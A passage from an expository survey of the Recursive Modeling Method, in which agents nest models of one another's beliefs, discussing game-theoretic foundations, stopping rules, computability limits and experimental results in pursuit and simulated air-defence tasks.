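The result for two players who don't know each other's choices is more useful. Each has a *conjecture*, a set of probabilities for the other's actions. A fact is *mutual knowledge* if everyone knows it, meaning they give it probability 1, whether or not anyone knows that the others do. If the payoffs, the players' rationality and the conjectures are all mutual knowledge, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose R1 thinks R2 might go to P2. R1 knows R2's payoffs, what R2 expects of R1, and that R2 is rational, so P2 must be a best response to what R2 expects. The same holds for every action that either robot thinks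 the other might take, which makes the conjectures an equilibrium.

Games with three or more players need two further conditions. The conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a *common prior*, which means that their probabilities differ only because they have received different information. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two players each choose heads or tails, one hoping to match and the other hoping not to. A third player can take a sure 2 or a bet that pays 3 if they match and 0 otherwise. All three agree that each of the first two is equally likely to choose heads or tails. But the third, who doesn't share a prior with the others, thinks that their choices will match with probability 3/4, so expects 2.25 from the bet and takes it. In the game's only equilibrium, the choices are independent, the bet is worth 1.5, and the third player takes the sure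 2.

None of these conditions includes common knowledge of the payoffs or of rationality. But Polak (1997), in *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality*, shows that in games of complete information, where the payoffs are common knowledge, Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions do imply common knowledge of rationality.

The objection to computing an equilibrium still holds in a different form. R1 needs to know exactly what R2 expects R1 to do, and R2 needs to know exactly what R1 expects R2 to do, even though R1 doesn't need endless layers of knowledge. As an example of such knowledge, Aumann and Brandenburger describe a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about customers, but they add that they don't want to make too much of it. Their theorem applies to players who already have this knowledge and gives R1 no way to acquire it.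 RMM's deeper layers are an attempt to estimate what R2 expects, and the robots that went wrong in the game without trees did so because their estimates were bad.

### Types and nested models

Game theory represents what agents believe about one another with types, which Harsanyi introduced in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). In Aumann and Brandenburger's version, a type consists of a payoff function, an action and a probability distribution over the other players' types.

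A finite set of types can represent an endless regress of beliefs because types refer to one another. Suppose R1 has a single type, which assigns probability 0.1 to R2 being the sighted type, and the sighted type of R2 assigns probability 1 to R1 being that single type. These two assignments determine what R1 thinks R2 thinks R1 thinks, and so on to any depth. An RMM structure contains a separate model for every layer, so it has to end at some depth. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that types can represent any endless hierarchy of beliefs that meets minimal coherence conditions, although the list of types may have to be infinite.

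Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee describe the recursive model structure as a close relative of these systems, with a finite depth and added sub-intentional and no-information models. They also argue that the finite depth loses nothing. Below the layer where an agent's knowledge runs out, a system of types could only give equal probability to every possible type at every layer. This adds no information, so they conclude that a no-information model can replace it. The argument is sound if R1 knows nothing about the modelled agent, including its payoffs, but it fails if R1 knows the payoffs but not the beliefs. For example, if R1 treats all of R2's possible forecasts as equally likely, an R2 that can see P2 goes there with probability 15/16, but a no-information model of R2 would make it 1/3.

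RMM has an advantage in cases where one agent is wrong. For most of the 1967 paper, Harsanyi assumed that the players' probabilities are consistent, as if they came from one common prior. The robot example violates this assumption. R1 gives probability 0.9 to an R2 that is unaware of P2 and certain that R1 has only two options, when R1 has three. Under a common prior that gave R1's actual type any chance, that R2 could not rule this type out. Types without a common prior can represent such mistakes, but then the theorem for three or more players no longer applies.

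### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi (1982) disagreed with Kadane and Larkey in a comment that shares their paper's title, *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He argued that game theory's solutions describe rational action when all the players expect each other to be rational, and that rejecting those solutions throws away valuable information. Even when players doubt each other's rationality, he added, the solutions can help them form reasonable expectations.

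How useful that information is depends on the game. Common knowledge of rationality alone lets players delete any action that some alternative beats whatever the others do, and repeat this in the smaller game until no such actions remain. In the robot game without trees, this deletes nothing. Even staying put is a best response for R1 if it thinks R2 is equally likely to go to either point, since all three of R1's actions are then worth 3. All nine cells of the table remain possible, so Harsanyi's argument also needs the premise that rational players would settle on the same solution.

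Still, the criticism applies to RMM's bottom layer. When R1 models R2 as assigning equal probabilities to R1's actions, it assumes that R2 has no idea that R1 is rational. If R1 has reason to think otherwise, using the no-information model discards that information. In the game without trees, two robots with no-information models at the bottom of three-layer structures get 1 and either 0 or 2, whereas they would get 5 each if they trusted each other to look for the equilibrium best for both.

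Critics also object that the subjective approach gives a player a rule for using its probabilities but doesn't explain where they come from. Kadane and Larkey treat that as a matter for evidence, which is a good answer if the player has watched its opponent before but a weak one if the opponent is a stranger. Equilibrium theory has a similar gap, because it often depends on a common prior. Robert Aumann proved in 1987 that rational players with a common prior will be in a *correlated equilibrium*, a broader concept than Nash equilibrium that allows players' choices to depend on linked signals. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, argues that Aumann's defence of the common prior is purely formal and that it is hard to say what the assumption means for real players. The survey *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* also concludes that this kind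 of justification for Nash equilibrium is unsatisfactory, partly because of the common prior.

Equilibrium is easier to defend when agents have had time to adjust to each other. Binmore and others have explained equilibria as the result of an evolutionary process, and drivers can keep to the same side of the road without modelling one another's beliefs. Robots that meet for the first time in a damaged reactor have no such history.

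## Where should the nesting stop, and what belongs at the bottom?

Two robots using RMM begin their predictions at the deepest layer of the model, even if they have no shared history. The method's answers can therefore depend on how deep that layer is and what it contains. Gmytrasiewicz, Durfee and their colleagues revised their view of both more than once before 1995.

### The early stopping rules

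Originally, an agent nested models down to a known finite depth and passed the predictions back up. Vidal and Durfee point out that this is correct only if the agent knows it has used every layer of knowledge there is. If the agent guesses the depth, its answer can depend on that guess.

Suppose two robots can each reach a site by a narrow bridge or a wide road. If both take the bridge, they block each other and get 0. If both take the road, they get 1 each, and if they split up, they get 2 each. (The figures in Vidal and Durfee's main example fit a game with these payoffs.) If the bottom layer gives the other robot's two choices equal probabilities, the bridge is worth 1 and the road 1.5, so a robot one layer up takes the road. A robot that expects the other to take the road prefers the bridge, by 2 to 1, and one that expects the other to take the bridge prefers the road, by 2 to 0. The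 recommendation therefore flips with every extra layer and depends only on whether the number of layers is odd or even.

When the depth of nesting was unknown, a later version of RMM added layers until the predictions settled or began to repeat, and in some cases averaged the conflicting predictions. In the bridge game, the average gives each route a probability of 1/2. But a robot that expects the other to take the bridge half the time always takes the road, so two robots that reasoned this way would both take the road. The average also differs from the game's symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which each robot takes the bridge with probability 1/3, which makes both routes equally good.

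Durfee, Lee and Gmytrasiewicz (1993), in *Overeager Reciprocal Rationality and Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, tried to close this gap. They suspected that RMM missed the equilibrium because it committed itself to one prediction too early. Instead of giving the best action probability 1, they gave every action a share that grew with its expected payoff:

prob(i) = uᵢᵏ / (u₁ᵏ + … + uₙᵏ)

Here uᵢ is the expected payoff of action i, and k controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. If k is 0, all actions are equally likely. If k is 1, a robot facing an even split in the bridge game takes the bridge with probability 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. If k is very large, the robot almost always takes the better route. The 1993 method used a small k at the bottom and raised it at each layer above, so that the deepest and least reliable layers had less influence.

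However slowly k rose, the predictions moved from 1/2 towards 1/3 and then away to "always" and "never". Vidal and Durfee worked out why. For each k, the formula returns one probability unchanged, so a robot that expects the other to act with that probability would do the same. Deviations from this probability shrink from layer to layer while k is below about 1.70, and grow once k is above that. At 1.70 the probability is still 0.4175, well above 1/3, and it reaches 1/3 only as k goes to infinity. A designer could keep the predictions close to 1/3 only by already knowing that answer when choosing each k.

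Vidal and Durfee also showed that the method cannot, in general, reach an equilibrium with random choices when the two players have different payoffs. The predictions then either cycle or settle on a single action. For symmetric games with two actions, they gave a formula for calculating the equilibrium directly, so there is no need to approximate it with nested models.

Instead of using the graded formula, R1 can represent its doubt about how deeply R2 reasons with the alternative models of the 1995 version. In the bridge game, it might give probability 0.6 to an R2 that reasons one layer deep and takes the road, and 0.4 to an R2 that reasons one layer deeper and takes the bridge. The bridge is then worth 1.2 to R1 and the road 1.4, so R1 takes the road. R1's choice still depends on the depth, but through a probability that it can defend or revise. However, R1 has a larger structure to solve.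 Vidal and Durfee suggested that an agent may sometimes do better to assume common knowledge and compute an equilibrium, which takes less computation, though they could not say how many layers of real knowledge would justify the assumption.

### When the bottom layer decides the answer

Every branch in the 1995 version still ends, usually in a no-information model, which uses equal probabilities. These probabilities made little difference in the example of the two robots at the observation points, where R1 thought there was only a 0.1 chance that R2 could see P2. They can make a large difference if that chance is 0.5.

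Suppose an R2 that can see P2 thinks R1 will go there with probability q, and splits the rest evenly between R1 going to P1 and staying put. R2 then expects 4 − q from going to P2 and 1 + 3q from staying put, so it changes its mind at the threshold of 0.75 found earlier. With p at 0.5, this gives:

| q | R2's payoff at P2 | R2's payoff staying put | R2's choice if it sees P2 | R1's payoff at P1 | R1's payoff at P2 | R1's choice |
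|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.67 | 2 | P2 | 3 | 2 | P1 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 | P2 | 3 | 2 | P1 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 | Stay put | 1 | 2 | P2 |

Changing only the number at the bottom of the structure switches R1's best choice from P1 to P2. If R1 uses the standard 1/3 and the truth is 0.8, it drives to P1 expecting 3 and gets 1. A q of 0.8 is plausible, since R2 would have good reason for it if it believed that R1 doubted R2's ability to see through the trees.

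The flip is abrupt because RMM assumes that R2 always takes its best action, however small the advantage. Between q = 0.7 and q = 0.8, R2's payoffs hardly change, yet its predicted behaviour reverses completely. The graded formula of 1993, whatever its faults as a route to equilibrium, would have lowered R2's predicted probability of going to P2 only from 0.36 to 0.33, with k at 1.

### What equal probabilities assume

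Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's claim that no-information models "faithfully summarize" ignorance has a further weakness. The equal probabilities don't favour any action on the list, but they depend on how the list is drawn up. This is an old objection to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when nothing favours one over another.

In the robot game, R2's third option is "staying put or doing something else", which combines everything from recharging to returning to base. If a designer listed five such activities separately, a no-information model of R2 would assign a probability of 1/7 to R2 going to P2, instead of 1/3. A finer list of R1's actions can reverse R1's decision, even with the same terrain and payoffs. Suppose R1's planning program offers seven routes to P2 and one to P1, and R1 assumes that R2 lists them all. With staying put, R1 has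 nine actions, and the no-information model assigns a probability of 7/9 to R1 going to P2. That is above 0.75, so the R2 that can see P2 stays put, and at p = 0.5 R1 goes to P2 instead of P1.

A designer could count actions with the same payoffs as one, which would merge seven equally long routes but not seven that differ slightly in fuel use. Grouping actions by purpose seems sensible here, but the probabilities would then reflect the designer's judgement about what matters as well as the agent's ignorance.

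Equal probabilities also give weight to actions that a rational agent would hardly ever take. Staying put is a best response for R1 if it expects R2 to split evenly between the two points, but with any other forecast, going to P1 or P2 is strictly better. The no-information model still gives staying put a probability of 1/3.

If R2 knew R1's payoffs and knew that R1 was rational, it could do better than the no-information model without knowing anything about R1's beliefs. Suppose R2 treats every forecast that R1 might hold as equally likely. R1 then goes to P2 for 5/8 of the forecasts, goes to P1 for 3/8, and stays put for a negligible share. An R2 that can see P2 still goes there, because 5/8 is below the 0.75 at which its decision would change, but going there is now worth only 0.5 more than staying put, compared with about 1.67 under the no-information model.

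This second criticism, like Harsanyi's, applies only if R2 knows something about R1. The remedy is to add another layer or to replace the single model with several. At p = 0.5, for example, R1 could give probability w to models in which q is below 0.75 and 1 − w to models in which it is above. R1 then expects R2 to be at P2 with probability 0.5w and should go to P1 if w is more than 1/2, so it doesn't need an exact value for w.

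By 2005 the no-information model had a smaller role. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi list it among the simple sub-intentional models, as one hypothesis about how another agent might behave.

### Why an agent cannot nest models forever

Every stopping point is open to objection, but never stopping causes problems too. In the bridge game, the predictions never settle. A more basic problem is that the calculation may never end. Suppose each robot has the other's program and runs it to see what the other will do. R1's run of R2's program then includes R2's run of R1's program, which includes another run of R2's, and neither robot ever reaches a decision. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned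 by asking what Westley thinks Vizzini will think.

A better program cannot avoid the problem in general. Suppose R1 had a program that could read any robot's code and correctly predict which of two actions the robot would choose. An engineer could program R2 to run a copy of it on R2's own code and do the opposite of what it predicts, which would make the prediction wrong. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi credit Binmore with pointing out in 1990 that an agent may choose suboptimally against others simply because its choices are computable. They compare this to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever finish.

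Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved a precise version of this. Earlier work had modelled players with limited reasoning as finite automata, machines with a fixed amount of memory. Every strategy that an automaton can play has a best response that an automaton can also play, but there may be no automaton that can find it. Zame and Nachbar showed that replacing automata with Turing machines, the standard model of everything a computer can calculate, doesn't solve the problem. In a large class of games that players repeat endlessly while valuing later rounds less, some strategies that a computer can play have no best response that a computer can play. One such game is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, although both would do better by cooperating.

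An endless quiz shows, in simplified form, how this can happen. In round n, the opponent asks whether program number n will eventually print "yes" or "no", and the player answers by choosing one of two moves with equal immediate payoffs. The opponent keeps running all the programs, and if one ever contradicts the player's answer, the opponent punishes the player in every later round. A computer can play this strategy, since it only has to run programs and wait. A best response must never give an answer that a program later contradicts. But for any computable player, there is a program that works out the player's answer to the question about that program and prints the opposite. Every computable player therefore gets at least one answer wrong and is eventually punished.

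The result matters less in practice because it concerns exact best responses. If the player discounts the future and has the opponent's program, it can, at least in principle, simulate the first thousand rounds against every possible sequence of its own moves and choose the best sequence. The later rounds are worth very little, and the player can make the loss as small as it likes by looking further ahead. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also accept approximation, and acknowledge that an I-POMDP agent with finite nesting can fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

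Self-reference can cause problems for beliefs even when computing power is not the issue. In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, Brandenburger and Keisler use "assumption" to mean a person's strongest belief, which implies all their other beliefs. They then consider a case in which Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then what she takes Bob to assume is true, so in her view his assumption is right, which is a contradiction. If she doesn't, then what she takes Bob to assume is false, and since she knows her own beliefs, she believes that his assumption is wrong, which is again a contradiction. The combination is therefore impossible, although each part of it makes sense. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that every belief model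 of a certain kind must have a "hole", a statement that the players can think about but cannot assume.

The paradox doesn't undermine Mertens and Zamir's result about types. Their construction limits players to probabilities over a well-behaved collection of events, whereas the paradox arises when players can form assumptions about anything an analyst could state in the model's own language. A designer therefore couldn't make R1's list of hypotheses cover every belief R2 could describe, but RMM's finite list isn't meant to do so.

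### Exact answers for endless beliefs

An agent can nevertheless handle some infinite hierarchies of belief exactly. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for *common p-belief*, a weaker form of common knowledge that Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced in 1989. Two agents have common 0.9-belief in a fact if each is at least 90% sure of it, each is at least 90% sure that both are at least 90% sure of it, and so on without end.

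The algorithm avoids going through the layers one by one by using a result from Monderer and Samet, who showed that the whole hierarchy is equivalent to a condition on a set of possible situations, or states. Whenever the true state is in the set, every agent must assign probability at least p to the true state being in the set and at least p to the fact in question. With finitely many states, a computer can search for such a set.

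Suppose that P2 is clear half the time. R1 can see whether it is, and radios R2 only if it is clear. The radio loses one message in ten. There are three states: the message arrives (probability 0.45), the message gets lost (0.05), and P2 is blocked (0.5). For a given set of states, the algorithm finds the lowest probability that either robot gives, in any of those states, to P2 being clear or to the true state being in the set. It then deletes the states responsible and repeats:

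- With all three states in the set, the lowest probability is 0, because R1 knows when P2 is blocked. The algorithm deletes that state.
- With two states left, the lowest probability is 1/11. An R2 that has heard nothing thinks it much more likely that P2 is blocked than that a message got lost. The algorithm deletes the state with the lost message.
- Only the state in which the message arrives is left. R2 is certain of it, and R1 gives it 0.9. Deleting it would leave nothing, so the answer is 0.9.

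When the message arrives, the robots therefore have common 0.9-belief that P2 is clear, meaning that each is at least 90% sure it is clear, at least 90% sure that the other is at least 90% sure, and so on to any depth. Suppose each robot gets 1 if they meet at P2 when it is clear, 0 if it goes there alone or finds P2 blocked, and 0.8 if it stays at base. Krafft and colleagues derive the rule that a robot should go if the level of common belief is above (0.8 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.8, so both set off. If staying at base were worth 0.95, neither would go.

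The algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of facts that describe the situation.

This doesn't conflict with the impossibility results, because Krafft and colleagues' algorithm solves a much narrower problem. It starts with a finite list of states, a probability for each, and a record of what each robot observes in each state. These determine every layer of belief in advance, so the robots never have to simulate each other's reasoning. By contrast, Zame and Nachbar's players may face any strategy that a computer can play, and Brandenburger and Keisler allow beliefs about any statement in the model's language, including statements about those beliefs.

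The algorithm also assumes a common prior, which does not hold in the example with the trees. To use it there, a designer would have to treat an R2 that has never heard of P2 as merely uncertain about it.

Players can also reason about every computable strategy if they are allowed to go beyond ordinary computation. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of any program, including programs that consult the device themselves. It avoids contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. If a program queries the device about whether it is more likely to choose the bridge or the road, and then takes the other route, the device gives each answer half the time. The program then chooses each route half the time, which is consistent with the answers.

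Wyeth and colleagues use such a device to solve a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. Kalai and Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others will actually do. But it was hard to find a wide class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players whose beliefs cover the class. Wyeth and colleagues' class includes every computable strategy, and players with such beliefs come close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game they know.

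The new strategies are *limit-computable*, which means that a computer can produce a series of approximations that eventually come as close as desired to the right answer, but it cannot compute how close each one is. A robot using this procedure in a damaged reactor would have to stop calculating at some point and act without knowing how far off its answer was.

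## Did the method work in tests, and how was its cost reduced?

Stopping the nesting at a finite depth guarantees that an RMM calculation ends, but it may not end soon enough. A robot in a damaged reactor has to act before the situation changes, and the computation it needs grows with both the number of agents and the number of layers of nesting.

Each added agent multiplies the size of every payoff matrix by the number of actions that agent can take. Filling in one entry means working out what would happen if the agents took that combination of actions, and how good the result would be for the matrix's owner. Each matrix also needs another one below it for every agent its owner models, so the number of matrices grows exponentially with the number of layers.

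In *Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality*, Vidal and Durfee (1995) calculated how much computation the method needs for the pursuit game, a standard test problem in distributed AI. Four predators chase a prey around a square grid. All five move at once, and no two can occupy the same square. The predators succeed if, before time runs out, they fill the four squares around the prey or pin it against a wall so that it cannot move. Each predator has five possible moves and the prey has four, so one matrix has 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 2,500 entries.

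The prey moves at random, so equal probabilities describe its moves correctly and it needs no matrix. A predator that uses one layer has only its own matrix. A second layer adds one for each of the other three predators, a third adds 9 and a fourth adds 27. With four layers, one predator needs 40 matrices, or 100,000 entries, to choose one move. A fifth layer would bring the total to 121. These counts are for one model of each predator. With two alternative models of each, four layers would take 259 matrices (1 + 6 + 36 + 216).

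### Opening only the branches that matter

Much of this work may be wasted, because many of the nested models would not change what the agent does. Vidal and Durfee therefore wrote an algorithm that builds the structure piece by piece:

1. The agent starts with its own payoff matrix and gives every other agent equal probabilities, as if its information ended there.
2. For each branch that it could open, it guesses what the modelled agent would do. It looks up the guess in a stored table of actions that RMM chose in similar situations in the past.
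3. It substitutes the guess for the equal probabilities, passes the result up to its own matrix, and calculates the *expected gain* from opening the branch.
4. It takes the branch with the highest expected gain. If that gain is above a cutoff, the agent computes the modelled agent's matrix, puts equal probabilities underneath it, passes the new prediction up and goes back to step 2. Otherwise it stops and takes the action that currently looks best.

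The expected gain is:

gain = P(new action, new forecast) − P(old action, new forecast) − time cost

Here P(a, f) is the payoff the agent expects from action a if the others behave according to forecast f. The time cost rises with the size of the matrix to compute, the time needed to pass the result up, and the time already elapsed. A designer can make the cost of elapsed time grow without limit as a deadline approaches, which forces the agent to stop computing and act.

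Both payoffs in the formula use the new forecast, so the gain measures how much the agent benefits from changing its action. The more obvious rule of opening whichever branch most raises the agent's estimate of its payoff would lead the agent to avoid information that lowers that estimate.

If R1 gives R2's three actions equal probabilities, it favours P2, with an expected payoff of 2.67. But if the stored cases suggest that R2 goes to P2 40% of the time and otherwise stays put, P1 is worth 2.6 to R1 and P2 only 2. A rule that opened the branch only when doing so raised R1's estimate would leave it closed, because the estimate would fall from 2.67 to 2.6. R1 would then drive to P2, where its expected payoff is only 2. Vidal and Durfee point out that ignoring a model doesn't change what the other agent will do, so their rule compares 2.6 with 2 and finds a gain of 0.6, before subtracting for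 the time needed to open the branch.

The rule also assigns no gain to information that only raises R1's estimate for the option it would already choose. If the stored cases suggested that R2 goes to P1 60% of the time and otherwise stays put, R1's estimate for P2 would rise to 3.2. R1 was going to P2 anyway, so the gain before accounting for time would be zero.

Vidal and Durfee set the cutoff at 0 in their tests, so an agent opened a branch only if it expected that branch alone to lead it to a better action. An agent using this cutoff can miss two branches that matter only in combination. A cutoff slightly below 0 would catch some of these cases but require more computation.

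### Results in the pursuit game

In the tests, a predator's payoff for a move was the change in its distance to the prey, plus 5 for each of the four quadrants around the prey that contained a predator. The second part rewarded the predators for spreading out. Vidal and Durfee compared their algorithm with RMM searched in full to one, two, three and four layers, and with a greedy rule by which each predator just gets as close to the prey as it can. All figures are averages of 20 or more runs:

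| Method | Matrices per decision | Moves to catch the prey | Total time if one matrix takes 1% of a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 | never | never |
| Two layers | 4 | 23.4 | 24.3 |
| Three layers | 13 | 22.4 | 25.3 |
| Four layers | 40 | 17.3 | 24.2 |
| Pruned | 4.2 | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| Greedy | none | 41.97 | 42.0 |

The last column follows Vidal and Durfee's formula for total time, t × (1 + N × x), where t is the number of moves, N the number of matrices per decision, and x the time to compute one matrix as a fraction of the time to make a move. Full search to four layers beats pruning only if x is below about 0.002. The greedy rule is best if x is above about 0.3, because a predator that spends too long thinking loses more than it gains. The formula leaves out the time an agent spends deciding which branch to open, which Vidal and Durfee argue is short compared with the time spent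 computing a matrix.

The pruned search used about as many matrices as the two-layer search but caught the prey almost five moves sooner, so its advantage came from choosing the right matrices. The pruned search and the full four-layer search differed by only 1.2 moves, which could be chance, given about 20 runs per method and no published measure of spread.

The predators with one layer did worse than the greedy ones, which followed a simple rule and made no forecast. The one-layer predators maximised expected utility, but they assigned equal probabilities to everybody else's moves, so they could not predict one another and never got next to the prey.

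The pruned search also relied on a table that Vidal and Durfee built beforehand by generating random positions, running RMM to three or four layers on each and storing the results. There are about 410 billion distinct positions, so they treated all distances above two squares within a quadrant as the same, which left around 3,000 kinds of position. Most kinds had about five stored results. If each result took one run, building the table required between 195,000 and 600,000 matrices. Compared with a full four-layer search, pruning saves about 36 matrices per decision, or some 2,650 in an average chase, so the savings exceed the matrices used to build the table after roughly 75 to 225 chases. A designer who changed the payoffs or added a predator would have to rebuild the table.

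The stored results depended only on where the animals stood. That was enough because all four predators had the same payoffs and reasoned in the same way, so a predator's position determined what it would think. Every predator's model of the others' payoffs was also correct for this reason. The experiment therefore tested how well RMM coordinates agents that model each other correctly, and how much computation this takes, but not the harder case of R1 and R2, in which one robot is unsure what the other knows. Vidal and Durfee recognised that in more complex problems the table would have to take account of an agent's beliefs as well as its position, which would make it much harder to decide which situations count as similar.

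### Revising the models from what others do

An agent that starts out unsure about the others can improve its models by watching them. Gmytrasiewicz and colleagues added this to RMM in the late 1990s. Their method changes the modelling probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. As Gmytrasiewicz describes it, the agent multiplies the probability of each model by the probability which that model gave to the observed behaviour, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

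new probability of M = (old probability of M × probability of the behaviour according to M) / (the same product summed over all the models)

R1, for example, starts with a probability of 0.1 that R2 can see P2. Suppose R1 can watch R2 for a few seconds before setting off. An R2 that can see P2 would turn towards it in that time with probability 0.8, and an unaware R2 would turn that way by chance with probability 0.2. If R2 turns towards P2, R1 calculates:

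| Model of R2 | Old probability | Probability of the turn | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can see P2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Unaware of P2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

R1 still thinks R2 is probably unaware of P2, but the probability that R2 knows about it is now 0.31, above the threshold of 0.25, so R1 goes to P1 instead of P2. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability to 0.64. If R2 had not turned, the probability would have fallen from 0.1 to about 0.03.

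The example uses softened predictions because RMM itself gives R2's best action probability 1. With RMM's predictions, seeing R2 at P2 once would permanently settle which model is right, even if the reading from R1's camera was wrong. If R2 drove to P1, which neither model allows, every product would be zero and the rule would give no answer.

Including a no-information model on the list solves the second problem. Suppose R1 gives this model a probability of 0.05. The model assigns probability 1/3 to R2 going to P1, so after R2 drives there, it is the only model left with any probability. R1 has learned that neither of its other models fits R2, and it goes back to treating R2's three actions as equally likely. The rule can only move probability among the models on R1's list, so R1 would need another way to find a better model.

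This kind of revision is useful only if R1 can observe R2 before acting or meets R2 again. Unlike the later interactive POMDPs, RMM does not include the chance to learn in an action's value.

### Air defence with people and programs

The largest tests of RMM used simulated air defence. One version used the two batteries and six missiles from Gmytrasiewicz's example of multiple equilibria, and each battery chose its own targets. The obvious mistake is for both to fire at the same missile. If an interceptor hits 90% of the time, the first shot at a missile with a warhead of size 400 reduces expected damage by 360, and a second shot reduces it by only 36 more.

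Over 100 runs, Gmytrasiewicz compared four ways of choosing targets for missile-defence batteries. RMM batteries modelled each other, human players used their own judgement, and random batteries picked missiles at random. Independent batteries ignored each other and picked the missile with the highest product of threat and hit probability, where threat depended on the warhead's size and its distance from the defended territory. Teams of two RMM batteries did better than the human and independent teams, which performed about equally well.

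The human players were graduate students in computer science and electrical engineering who knew the criteria for choosing targets. Some took the three missiles farthest to their own side, which duplicated shots when the missiles were bunched in the middle. Others chose the largest warheads, or weighed size against hit probability but took too little account of their partner. Gmytrasiewicz expected that trained air-defence crews would have done better, but the military's doctrine was classified.

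Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee gave exact averages for a related test with seven missiles and both long-range and short-range interceptors. Each battery fired one interceptor in each of three rounds. Each RMM battery began with a probability of 0.6 that its partner had both kinds of interceptor, 0.2 that it had only long-range ones and 0.1 that it was out of action, and assigned the remaining 0.1 to a no-information model. *Demonstration of Rational Communicative Behavior in Coordinated Defense* (Noh and Gmytrasiewicz, 1999) defines the expected damage as the total warhead size of the untargeted missiles plus, for each targeted missile, its warhead size multiplied by the chance that the shot misses. The warheads ranged in size from 350 to 470, and no team could bring the damage below 350 because six interceptors always let at least one missile through.

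These are the averages for batteries that could not exchange messages, over 100 runs for teams made up only of RMM batteries and 20 for teams with a human player:

| Condition | Battery 1 | Battery 2 | Missiles targeted | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fully working | RMM | RMM | 5.95 | 717 |
| | RMM | Human | 5.70 | 797 |
| | Human | Human | 5.75 | 800 |
| Battery 2 has only long-range interceptors | RMM | RMM | 5.83 | 852 |
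| | RMM | Human | 5.75 | 863 |
| | Human | RMM | 5.40 | 896 |
| | Human | Human | 5.30 | 997 |
| Battery 2 fires at random | RMM | Random | 4.86 | 1,080 |
| | Human | Random | 4.85 | 1,116 |
| Battery 2 out of action | RMM | None | 3.00 | 1,742 |
| | Human | None | 3.00 | 1,787 |

When both batteries worked, the RMM team took about 10% less damage than the human team. The difference of 83 is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is a little weaker than that suggests, because the runs were not independent. The 20 students filled 40 places in the human teams alone, so some must have played more than once.

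It is less clear how much of the lead came from modelling the partner. A lone RMM battery took 45 less damage than a lone human, and neither had a partner to coordinate with, so part of the larger gap between the two-battery teams may come from more accurate arithmetic.

The mixed teams, which paired a human with an RMM battery, only partly supported RMM's claim to work with partners of any kind. With both batteries working, replacing one human with an RMM battery reduced the damage only from 800 to 797. In the RMM battery's intentional models, the partner maximised expected utility, but the students often didn't. When the second battery had only long-range interceptors, however, an RMM battery with a human partner did almost as well as two RMM batteries. Perhaps a partner with fewer targets to choose from is easier to predict, even if it chooses badly.

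In one run, however, the human team did slightly better, ending with expected damage of 1,002 against the RMM team's 1,020. Most of the missiles were heading for the first battery, so both batteries rated the same ones as the most dangerous. The two RMM batteries fired at the same missile in the last round, and the two humans did so in the second.

None of the batteries played an equilibrium strategy, so the tests don't show whether RMM does better than equilibrium play, which Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee had rejected on theoretical grounds. The tests also involved little nesting. The batteries in the seven-missile test had no deeper knowledge of each other's beliefs, so the results support modelling a partner's abilities and preferences much more than modelling its beliefs.

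### Deciding against the clock

An air-defence battery has limited time to calculate during an attack. Noh and Gmytrasiewicz (1999), in *Towards Flexible Multi-Agent Decision-Making Under Time Pressure*, used the air-defence simulation to test two ways of saving time, both of which do some of the work before the attack.

In the first approach, the battery uses rules compiled in advance to restrict which actions it considers, then runs RMM on the remaining actions. With seven missiles and the option of holding fire, the matrix for two batteries has 8 × 8 = 64 entries. Rules that left each battery three actions would reduce this to nine. The rules take almost no time to apply, but they remove the same number of actions however much time the battery has.

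The second method adjusts to the time available. Beforehand, the designers measure how much decisions improve as the agent includes more information, which gives a *performance profile*. During the attack, the battery calculates how urgent the situation is, meaning how much it loses with each moment of delay. It starts with a small amount of information and adds more as long as the profile predicts an improvement that outweighs the loss from delay. Adding information in steps also takes some time. Noh and Gmytrasiewicz found that both methods reduced computation time while keeping performance good.

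The second method could go wrong in cases like the pursuit game, where capture times, a rough performance profile, don't improve steadily with each added layer. Going from two layers to three took nine more matrices and saved only one move, while going from three to four took 27 more and saved five. A predator that stopped as soon as another layer brought little benefit would stop at two or three and miss the largest improvement. To avoid this, an agent would have to look at the whole profile, which would have to come from situations like its own.

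### When deeper models pay in a market

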